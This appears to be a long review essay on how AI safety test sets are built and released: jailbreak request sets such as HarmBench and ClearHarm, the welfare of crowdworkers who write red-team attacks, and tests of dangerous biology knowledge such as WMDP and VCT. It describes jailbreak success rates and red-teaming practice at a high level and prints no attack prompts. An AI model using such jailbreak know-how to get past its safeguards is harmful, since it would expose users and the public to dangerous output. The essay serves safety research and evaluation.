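Publishing requests in full lets other teams reuse them instead of writing new ones, a benefit that gets less attention than reproducibility. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites as an ethical point in its favour that all its experiments use public data sets, so the researchers created no new harmful content. The paper also acknowledges that a more accurate grader could help attackers refine their work.

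### Defenders gain more than attackers

Chao and colleagues expect developers to make models more resistant by training them on the archived jailbreaks. HarmBench offers some evidence that this kind of training works. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against one strong attack, which then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against the next most resistant model of similar size. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training. Their method also generated new attacks during training, so the result is weak evidence for the value of a fixed public archive.

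Publicity about one popular jailbreak, taken from a public website, helped only the company that could update its own service. The jailbreak failed on every request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in tests by Chao and colleagues, who think OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. It still worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, a model with downloadable weights.

Giving companies advance notice is also of limited help. Zou and colleagues expected their printed examples to stop working because they had warned the companies, but they said it was unclear whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness.

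None of the three papers measures what attackers gain, so the claim that defenders gain more is a judgment. It may well be correct for requests alone. For attack wordings, whether it holds depends on how many vulnerable models will never be patched.

Withholding material does not show that a team has thought harder about defence. Happe and Cito audited hacking-agent papers, of which 27 released code or prompts and 27 did not. Eleven of the papers that released material (41%) described some countermeasure, even if only generic advice to defenders, compared with seven of those that did not (26%). The only concrete countermeasure in the latter group was withholding the material. These numbers are small, and the papers covered attack tools rather than test sets.

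Some papers from 2026 publish part of their material and restrict the rest. *REPRO* comes with its source code and starting prompts but without the full collection of successful attacks, which any vendor whose model appears in the study can request. *ContextualJailbreak* reports sharing its database of successful attacks only with the affected providers. It also uses automatic scoring so that fewer people have to read the answers. Dividing a release this way is sensible, but withholding a collection achieves less if the published code can produce another one. *ContextualJailbreak* adds that restricting further release would be right if evidence of net harm appeared, but by then copies of whatever the researchers had published would already be in circulation.

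### Requests with an innocent reading

Many harmful requests are not easy to recognise, though the four premises imply that they are. A student, a novelist or a security engineer may have a good reason to ask for something that a criminal also wants, and in that case refusing is not clearly right.

Mazeika and colleagues found requests throughout earlier test sets that many people might want answered for benign reasons. They went through their own candidates several times and removed or altered any requests of this kind. Chao and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that some of their 100 harmless requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about them. These requests are counterparts to the harmful ones and show whether a model is refusing a whole topic.

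Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, a data set from the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that the problem distorts results. They make two separate complaints about older sets:

- Some requests are ambiguous. Medical advice and arguments for extreme political opinions often appear as examples of harm, though at least one leading developer's rules permit answers to them. Developers may also draw different lines on violence or sexual content.
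- Some requests are dual-use. A legitimate question would bring out much the same information, so an attack can appear to succeed when it has merely turned the request into one that a model ought to answer.

Their remedy was a set of requests that have only a harmful use. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to propose categories, and chose biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The model then drafted the requests in the same conversation, with instructions to avoid dual-use information. The set has 179 requests, which FAR.AI considers enough for testing but not for training. Anyone can download it.

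In FAR.AI's internal tests, many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older sets were significantly less useful for extracting this material. The announcement gives no figures, but the result fits the reasoning that when a set contains only requests a model should refuse in any wording, any answer is clearly a failure.

ClearHarm's use of single-use requests also makes the set more sensitive. A published answer to an ambiguous request might be harmless or even useful, but a correct answer to a single-use request is useful only for causing harm. FAR.AI's release is still defensible as a list of requests, because a commercial chatbot wrote them and, unlike questions that test weapons knowledge, they need no correct answer on file. But a JailbreakBench-style archive built on ClearHarm, with the attacks that worked and the answers they produced, would be hard to defend. The search-engine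 argument would be weakest for such an archive, and mistakes would do the most harm.

So a test maker who improves the requests also has to change the release policy. Loosely written requests are safer to publish in full, but this is partly because they measure less.

### How open data sets are made and used

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, is the broadest survey of the field. It reviews 144 open data sets published between June 2018 and December 2024, covering bias, values and other aspects of safety as well as harmful requests. The reviewers started from their own list, asked researchers online for suggestions, and then followed references from paper to paper.

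Researchers wrote about half of the sets by hand (70 of 144). Most of these researchers also wrote the accompanying papers. Language models wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 sets published since 2023. Teams made up entirely of academic or nonprofit researchers produced 48% of the sets, industry teams produced 21%, and mixed teams produced the rest. More than three quarters of the sets are only in English.

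Reuse has grown quickly. In 2023, 10 of 43 new sets took some or all of their material from older ones, and in 2024, 34 of 59 did. JailbreakBench, which took nearly half its harmful requests from earlier work, is typical. Reuse saves effort and spares people from writing more harmful material. It also makes publication very hard to reverse, because withdrawing the original file leaves its requests in every set that borrowed them.

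Open data sets seldom come with formal limits on use, let alone access restricted to researchers with a suitable affiliation. The most common licence in the review, on 58 sets, is the MIT License, which allows almost any use, and only two sets have a more restrictive custom licence. The review included only data that anyone can download, so it could hardly have found many closed collections.

Röttger and colleagues also checked whether developers use this material, which matters for the claim that defenders benefit. They looked at 29 model releases, covering the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen reported safety results, and 11 of those used the developer's own undisclosed data. Only 14 open data sets appeared in any of the release documents. The most popular was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench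 were not among the five most used.

Public evidence suggests that open sets of harmful requests have been more useful to researchers than to the companies releasing models. However, release documents do not list everything a company does, and Chao and colleagues count the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5 among JailbreakBench's early users.

### Public sets still in use in late 2026

Researchers still use the old sets. According to Golchin and Wetter's *Intent Laundering* (2026), AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives together had more than 5,700 citing papers by early 2026. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (April 2026) uses AdvBench, with a reported 520 items in its request file, and WildJailbreak, a 2024 set based on jailbreaks that people had tried in practice. Jailbreak papers from September still cite HarmBench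 and JailbreakBench.

AdvBench and HarmBench are popular, but researchers have criticized the quality of both. Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests are nearly identical to another in the set. Mazeika and colleagues had already counted only 58 distinct requests in it. HarmBench has much less duplication, but Golchin and Wetter fault both sets for stating criminal intent far more openly than real attackers do. A model that refuses such requests may look safer than it is. These problems somewhat weaken the reproducibility argument, since a test with reproducible results may still measure the wrong thing.

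Artificial Analysis launched a commercial ranking on 1 December 2026 that combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with an adversarial set of its own. It scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It starts with harms that have no legitimate use and that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out questions where the right response is a matter of judgment. This selection is close to FAR.AI's position on what a test should contain.

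## Paid workers who wrote attacks for Anthropic's 2022 data set

Anthropic paid members of the public to write attacks on chatbots, whereas the university teams behind AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench wrote their harmful requests themselves, borrowed them or generated them with a language model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. The resulting data set was about eight times the size of the most similar one then available. The people most at risk were the workers, who had to think of something harmful, ask for it and read the answers.

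### Recruitment, pay and warnings

Most of the writers (307) came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for small payments. The other 17 came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each task consisted of five conversations, usually on different topics. At each turn the chatbot gave two answers and the writer picked the more harmful one. This gave the writer two chances per turn to catch a bad answer and produced data for training a model to recognise harm, but it also doubled the amount the writer had to read.

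Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 per task. They could finish at least two tasks an hour, so Ganguli and colleagues put the pay at or above California's minimum wage, which was then $15. The Upwork writers earned $20 an hour.

About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 conversations each. At two five-conversation tasks an hour, each person would have spent about 60 hours trying to get a model to produce harmful text. Any harm from repeated exposure would have fallen mainly on them.

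Before designing the task, the researchers interviewed people who had worked on protecting staff from harmful content at large technology companies. Following their advice, the researchers used the instructions to explain the purpose of the work and describe the kinds of material a writer might see. No topic was compulsory, and the researchers told writers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. They also suggested taking breaks, going for a walk, talking to a friend over tea and limiting time on the task.

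Letting writers choose their own topics protects them, but it leaves gaps in the data. For example, nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models were trained partly on code. A team that wants to fill such gaps has to assign topics, which makes the writers' right to decline much more important.

### The survey covered graders

After collecting the attacks, Anthropic hired people to read 1,000 of the conversations, judge whether each attack had succeeded and label its topic. Three graders read each conversation. The researchers worried more about the graders than about the attack writers, since the graders would be reading harmful exchanges they had no part in writing, and gave them stronger protection.

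| | Attack writers | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Mechanical Turk (307) and Upwork (17) | Upwork only |
| Pay | By the task on Mechanical Turk, by the hour on Upwork | At least $20 an hour |
| Avoiding material | Chose their own topics | Saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it |
| Support | Written advice and ways to contact the researchers | A shared chat channel with the researchers and other graders |
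| Published wellbeing results | None | 49 survey responses from 15 people |

The graders' survey asked how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. The positive feelings scored higher, but not very high, with averages of 1.73 for attentive and 0.92 for inspired. Some graders added that the tasks were fun.

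These results are reassuring about the graders as a group, but they are weak evidence. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it out irregularly. They had no measurements from before the work began, and the graders were describing the job to the people who paid them. An average could also hide one person who was doing badly.

Ganguli and colleagues say, based on surveys and informal feedback, that the writers also enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. But they publish wellbeing figures only for the graders. Those figures leave out the 307 Mechanical Turk workers, who were the largest group and had the least contact with the researchers.

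The paper reports only an "informal, internal" ethical review, which consisted of reading earlier research, consulting industry experts, trying out the work in-house and adjusting the task along the way. The workers agreed to written terms warning that Anthropic might publish their conversations without their names. The data set's documentation includes a standard question about whether people could later withdraw their consent, but the answer only lists ways to contact the researchers.

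### Anthropic's reasons for and against publication

Anthropic released the conversations, including the models' answers, in August 2022. Ganguli and colleagues explained the reasons for and against releasing them, which few teams had done at the time.

Anthropic's team argued that releasing the data would help researchers find and fix failures sooner. Others could use it to build filters for harmful text or to automate red teaming, and researchers had already made good use of a smaller public set. Many groups also could not afford to collect such data themselves, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing had raised the total at least tenfold.

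Against publication, they listed five risks:

- Someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model. Two months earlier, an independent researcher had trained a model on hateful posts from the web forum 4chan.
- The conversations could upset people who read them.
- Personal information might remain in the text. One cluster of 916 attacks had tried to extract such information. Anthropic removed everything that an automatic filter caught, but warned that the filter could miss some.
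- Attackers might learn of unknown weaknesses in systems already in use.
- Journalists or critics might pick out the worst examples, which would be bad publicity for Anthropic.

Ganguli and colleagues read a sample of the data and consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that were deploying language models. Most of those consulted favoured release. The researchers concluded that the benefit to research outweighed the potential harm, but said they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

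Anthropic's criticism of its own process was fair. The people consulted were among those most likely to want the data, and an outside panel would probably have ignored the harm bad publicity could do to the company. An ethics board might not have solved the problem, since federal rules require boards to disregard the long-range effects of applying research. It would have been more useful in reviewing how the workers were treated.

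### Participants, employees and contractors

Besides buying attack texts, Anthropic asked the writers about their age, ethnicity, education and disabilities (115 answered), estimated how good each writer was at attacking, and surveyed the graders about their feelings. Under the Common Rule's definition, that makes these workers human subjects. A university doing this with federal money would have had to submit the project to its ethics board, which might have found parts of it exempt from full review, as boards often do with anonymous surveys.

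Anthropic was spending its own money, so the Common Rule did not apply. Under that rule, the source of funding is the only legal difference, regardless of how distressing the work is. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) points out that crowdwork not intended for academic publication is likely to get only an internal compliance check or no review. A company without its own review board can hire an outside one.

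Each status brings some protection and lacks some:

- **Research participants** normally have to give informed consent and can stop without penalty. They have no claim to long-term care unless the study offers it.
- **Employees** have an employer with duties for their safety at work, and sometimes access to counselling. They may find it hard to refuse an assignment.
- **Contractors and crowdworkers** have whatever the contract and the platform give them. In the United States, minimum wage laws generally don't cover independent contractors, so Anthropic's comparison with California's rate describes a choice it made.

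A crowdworker who is also a research participant can stop at any time, but loses money by doing so if paid by the task. An ethics board can deal with this by requiring full payment for people who leave early.

Two data sets from 2026 show that practice still varies. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, hired native speakers through Upwork. The researchers warned the workers, showed them examples of the worst material, asked them to confirm before starting, and stayed available on a chat channel. But they paid only $0.50 for each prompt translated and edited, and $0.20 for each model response judged. A worker would have to judge 100 responses an hour to earn the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its graders, though wages differ a lot between countries.

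*SURE* (2026) hired crowdworkers through a data company. The researchers told the company to warn the workers about harmful content and let it set the pay. The company did not have to tell the researchers who the workers were. Under this arrangement, the researchers may never find out whether anyone was harmed.

### How red teaming affects people

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reported that there was still little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. There is more now, but most of it consists of interviews with small groups.

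The most direct measurements come from South Korea. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. Participants spent up to 45 minutes getting chatbots to produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves, and completed psychological questionnaires before and after.

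Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, each with an effect size (Cohen's d) of about 1. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought somewhat less well of their group, while their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. None later reported lasting distress.

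The study had much stricter safeguards than most red teamers get. An ethics board had approved it, the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and staff trained in counselling watched for distress. Participants could stop early and still receive full pay. The screening probably made the measured effects smaller than they would be in an unselected group. On the other hand, the study had no comparison group, measured only the immediate effect and made participants attack their own identity, which most red teaming does not.

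Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were doing something useful for their community. So people can value this work and want more of it even while it raises their distress. Anthropic's graders called the tasks fun, but comments like that can't rule out harm.

Longer-term evidence comes mainly from interviews. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which red teamers reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Those who were better at the work felt worse about themselves. Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from content moderation (reviewing what users post on websites) because red teamers have to play the part of someone malicious. They also cite a virtual-reality experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real.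 Participants showed signs of stress even when the character communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear it.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, and one interviewee said staff had to look after their own mental health. Junior people did much of the work, and one team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, testing for AI-generated pornography gradually passed to women, because men who disliked it moved or left and managers thought women were less likely to quit. That account comes mainly from one interviewee, but it suggests that being employed as staff does not in itself protect workers.

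Research on content moderators uses larger samples. In one survey that Pendse and colleagues cite, 93% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied moderators in the United States and abroad, with a comparison group of US technology-support and data-labelling workers. It warns that red teaming could involve the same repeated exposure, pressure from employers and poor support. This is plausible, but moderators may see thousands of graphic images or videos a day, and someone who writes text prompts for a few hours is exposed to much less.

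### Proposed safeguards and evidence that they work

Pendse and colleagues borrow many of their proposals from other jobs. They suggest that red teamers deliberately step out of a role as actors do, for instance by using a separate computer profile for attacks and talking afterwards about how the work felt. They follow therapists in suggesting that each person's assignments vary, and conflict photographers in suggesting that workers watch for their own early signs of stress. They also propose a professional body that could bargain for recovery time and health insurance. These ideas are sensible, but they rest on analogy, and Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red teamers.

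Qian, Shaw and colleagues list other safeguards, including blurring or greying out images, muting sound, and playing Tetris afterwards to disrupt visual flashbacks. They consider these tools effective, but the tools suit pictures and video better than text, and crowdworkers rarely have access to them.

Warnings are the most common safeguard, and their quality depends heavily on whoever designs the task. Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers, who had no shared standard and relied on their own sense of what was harmful. These designers often learned of a problem only from indirect signs after the work was finished. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Worker Discretion Advised*, then discussed possible designs with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 representatives of crowdwork platforms. The workers wanted clear and specific warnings, while the designers feared that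 too much detail would put people off. Deterring some people is arguably part of a warning's purpose, though it slows recruitment.

It is less clear whether warnings reduce distress. Qian, Suh and colleagues review earlier research which found that some warnings increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people who have been through trauma. But the case for warning workers does not depend on reducing distress, because workers need to know what a job involves to consent to it.

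None of these studies compared red teamers with and without a particular safeguard. Kim and colleagues offered a guided meditation, but only after the second set of questionnaires, so their figures can't show whether it helped. A company with a few hundred writers could test safeguards without much difficulty by randomly assigning breaks, debriefings or shorter shifts and using the same questionnaires, with a follow-up some weeks later.

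Until someone does that, the best-supported measures are those that plainly reduce exposure or pressure, such as Anthropic's previews and hourly pay, or having a language model write part of the data, as in *SURE*. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also recognises that testers may see disproportionate amounts of disturbing output and need mental health support.

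### Volunteers and people working alone

At public red-teaming events, volunteers attack AI systems for a few hours, often with no previous experience. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three such events. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

Organisers who want only a list of faults may not be doing research on their volunteers, and they don't employ them, so the volunteers may have no consent form and nobody to turn to afterwards. Pendse and colleagues quote a participant at a large event in 2023 who said that using your own experience gives more interesting results. Kim and colleagues also asked their participants to do this, with a counselling psychologist's help and a debriefing. An afternoon event could at least offer specific warnings, a free choice of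 topics, a quiet place to stop and a contact for later.

Independent researchers have even less support, because no organiser is responsible for them. Many red teamers are enthusiasts without a team. Pendse and colleagues suggest that people in different organisations form informal groups to talk about the strain. Confidentiality agreements may not prevent this, since they usually cover the weaknesses that testers find rather than how testers feel.

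Graduate students are somewhere in between. They made up 15 of the 22 makers and users of red-teaming data sets whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed. They can usually use a university counselling service, which the high school student in the same study presumably could not. An ethics board would normally want a parent's permission before someone under 18 joined a study of distressing material, but no board has to approve a teenager writing harmful requests at home.

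## Test questions about dangerous biology and chemistry

Writing test prompts that ask for insults or threats mainly risks upsetting the writer, but with dangerous biology and chemistry the greater danger is to the public. A test of whether a model knows something dangerous usually has to include the correct answer, which creates an information hazard, a risk that comes from true information becoming known.

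Two well-known tests dealt with this hazard in opposite ways. WMDP published its questions in 2024, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) withheld its questions in 2025. Nathaniel Li, Long Phan, Lennart Justen and Dan Hendrycks worked on both, so the difference probably reflects the questions more than anyone's general view of openness. Both tests measure what a model knows, whereas a refusal test measures whether the model will share that knowledge.

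### How experts chose and filtered the WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 are about biology, 412 about chemistry and 2,225 about computer security. A later version of the paper gives the total as 3,668. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

The team published the questions because AI companies kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers had none to work with. It especially wanted a shared test for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge so that a jailbreak can't extract it. The paper's own unlearning method cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. But the method was far from precise, and also removed much of the model's knowledge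 of ordinary virology.

Academics and technical consultants began by setting out the stages an attacker would go through, from the first idea to the finished weapon. They then wrote questions about knowledge that lies between what any student learns and what an attacker could use directly. A question could qualify in one of three ways:

- It covers a precursor, such as an established line of research that a more dangerous project would build on.
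- It covers a neighbour, close to the most sensitive part of a topic but outside it.
- It covers a component, one of several things an attacker would have to combine.

The idea is that a model that doesn't know these things probably doesn't know the dangerous ones either. But Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged any question they personally considered sensitive, and the team dropped it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts examined each question in those subjects for sensitive information.

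Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the release against two sets of US export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items and related technical data, while the Export Administration Regulations cover, among other things, civilian technology with military uses. Both can apply to information as well as goods, and people abroad can download a public release. Li and colleagues don't explain the lawyers' reasoning or say whether it led to any deletions, so another team would need its own legal advice.

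The process was careful, and dropping a question after a single flag was sensible. But the paper mentions no ethics board, and the people who judged the risk were working with a team that wanted to publish. Li and colleagues admit that the set "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". Even if every answer is harmless, the choice of topics shows readers what specialists worry about.

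### Who wrote the virology test and who can use it

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, wanted to know whether a model could help with a failed experiment as an experienced colleague would. Each VCT question describes a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own experience, of which 322 remained after review.

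| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Knowledge near dangerous topics | Practical troubleshooting in virology |
| Writers | Academics and technical consultants | Virologists with nearly six years' research experience on average |
| Quality check | At least two experts from different organisations | Double-blind review by other experts, then attempts by non-experts with web search |
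| Left out | Anything an expert flagged as sensitive | A small amount of material judged too hazardous, and anything non-experts could answer by searching |
| Access | Anyone | At SecureBio's discretion |

In project notes that appear to describe VCT, SecureBio ruled out open access and reserved the right to publish all, some or none of the test, or to give access on conditions. Large AI companies have the test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's description of it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. SecureBio also runs the test itself on companies' unreleased models.

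Private questions are also less likely to end up in models' training data. People taking a test can find public questions too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a few participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. For the private sets, they used code names and had participants agree not to share the questions.

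### What outsiders lose

Outsiders have to trust SecureBio on the quality of the questions, which is harder because expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the matched questions.

There are innocent explanations for the low human scores. The multiple-choice format requires a person to pick every correct statement from a list and gives no partial credit. The answer key is also the consensus of a few virologists, and an individual expert may disagree with it. But SecureBio reports that models consistently disagreed with the key in a few cases. An outside virologist who could see those questions might settle whether the models or the key were wrong.

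Companies rely on tests like VCT when they decide how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and VCT was among the three most common. Epoch AI considers such tests easier to interpret than the alternatives because they usually come with example questions. Publishing a few harmless examples therefore makes up for some of what is lost by keeping the rest secret. But the examples can't show whether the other questions are equally good, and a small developer still can't test its own model without SecureBio's agreement.

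An independent panel of virologists could check a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the sample's error rate. That would answer most of the scientific objections without putting the questions online.

### Closer questions measure more and reveal more

The closer a question is to real hazardous work, the more a tester can learn about the danger from a correct answer, and the more an attacker might learn too. Li and colleagues took many of WMDP's biology questions from open-access papers, so a model may have memorised the answers. For VCT, SecureBio threw out questions that a non-expert could answer with a search engine. This makes VCT a better test of expertise but, as with HarmBench's contextual requests, it weakens the case for publishing the answers.

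WMDP provides some evidence on how much testers learn by using more dangerous questions. It removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive but kept them as a private test. Two models got similar scores on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. If that holds generally, there is little reason to publish the more dangerous questions, and perhaps little reason to write them.

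The comparison is fairly weak, though. With 122 questions, a score can easily be off by eight percentage points by chance. The private questions also came from the same process and had the same format, so they can't show how a model would score on a harder kind of test.

A test question can measure a skill an attacker needs without coming close to the dangerous material itself. SecureBio says that every technique in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is standard and that researchers use these techniques daily for beneficial work. Much of the skill is the same whether the virus is harmless or deadly, so a tester can often measure it without asking about the most dangerous material.

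### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) took this approach in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

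Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

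The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three of the central tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.759 and p = 0.059), but the group with AI got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

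The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about those available in late 2026.

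Still, AI helped novices much more in on-screen tests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On VCT questions, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. The two studies used different people and tasks, but they suggest that a question set can overstate how much help a novice would get at the bench. Hong and colleagues' participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

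### Why the trial needed more review than a question set

Three groups examined the trial, and each had a different job:

- Advarra, a commercial ethics board, approved the plan and every change to it. Participants gave written consent and could leave without losing pay for the time they had worked.
- A biosafety committee, which reviews laboratory work with biological materials, also took part. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria and virus were harmless types, and the separate tasks did not add up to a dangerous product. All participants had safety training before they started.
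- An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

The ethics board was involved in the trial because the participants were human subjects, and the biosafety committee was involved because they were handling cells, bacteria and viruses. The trial's named funders were private, so the Common Rule probably did not require an ethics review, but the researchers arranged one anyway. A list of questions involves no human subjects or biological materials.

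Only the advisory board's work applies equally to a question set, and it is the part that ordinary research rules do not cover. The trial's board was not fully independent, because the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which both funded the trial, each had a representative on it. But the board had the authority to decide on publication, and the WMDP paper describes no comparable body.

A study can involve human subjects without using a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' participants sat at computers while the researchers recorded their answers, confidence and notes. The paper's ethics section covers privacy and confidentiality but doesn't name an ethics board. SecureBio also collected data from people when it had virologists take its test to provide a human score. A university running either project with federal funding would have to submit it to its ethics board, which might well find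 it exempt. The board's decision would concern the people answering the questions, so the hazard in the questions themselves could go unexamined.

Publishing the results can also be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues recognise that their paper could draw attention to what AI makes possible for novices. They argue that hiding the finding would leave governments and developers unprepared, and they published overall results without operational detail. That defence seems right for a general finding that many people already suspected, but it would be weaker for a paper that identified which dangerous topics a particular model handles best.

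### What US policy covers in late 2026

The main federal policy on dual-use biology, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), does not appear to cover question sets or the evaluation of AI models. The U.S. government issued it on 20 July under an executive order to revise or replace a 2024 policy. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of several listed ways. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body.

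The definition covers only research "with a biological agent". Purely computational work is not prohibited, even if it designs new agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a listed foreign country or institution. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that the computational work produced. The passage doesn't mention question sets, but if designing an agent on a computer is allowed, writing test questions about existing ones presumably is too. The policy is limited to the life sciences, so it doesn't apply to chemistry.

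Under a general clause of the U.S. Government policy, research institutions such as universities are to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of life sciences research. A sufficiently dangerous question set could fit that description, but the clause doesn't set up a review to decide whether a particular set does.

The details are not settled, as federal agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected implementation date, which is close to a separate deadline for listing entities of concern. One group of agencies is to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, and another will consider rules for privately funded research. For now, institutions without federal money are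 only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, but failing to do so could affect their chances of federal funding later.

Other recent measures also focus on physical materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, describes a new policy under which recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The policy places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on AI developers. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's biosafety rules to all biohazards and strengthening biosafety committees. The comment period closed on 19 October. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI in biology.

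Export controls are therefore the most likely of the rules discussed here to restrict the text of a question. Government testers have not agreed on a standard of their own either. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which reports on talks among ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, lists as an open question what evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

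### What an independent researcher can responsibly do

Someone working alone can't reproduce the checks behind WMDP, which took several experts per question and a team of advisers. The main difficulty is that a person without training in biosecurity may not recognise the detail that makes an answer dangerous. The safest rule is not to write new questions that need a hazardous answer on file, and not to publish material whose risk they can't judge. That still leaves useful work:

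- They can run WMDP on a model and record only the letter it chooses. This produces no new dangerous text. A low score is mildly reassuring, while a high score is a reason for specialists to look further.
- They can test refusals with an existing public set such as ClearHarm. It is enough to record whether the model refused, and to cut off the answer after a few words. Trying to find out whether the answer would work adds to the hazard and requires expertise they don't have.
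- They can test whether models refuse ordinary student questions about biology and chemistry. This gets less attention than dangerous answers, and it matters to many more people.
- They can ask SecureBio to run its tests or grant access, although it may say no.

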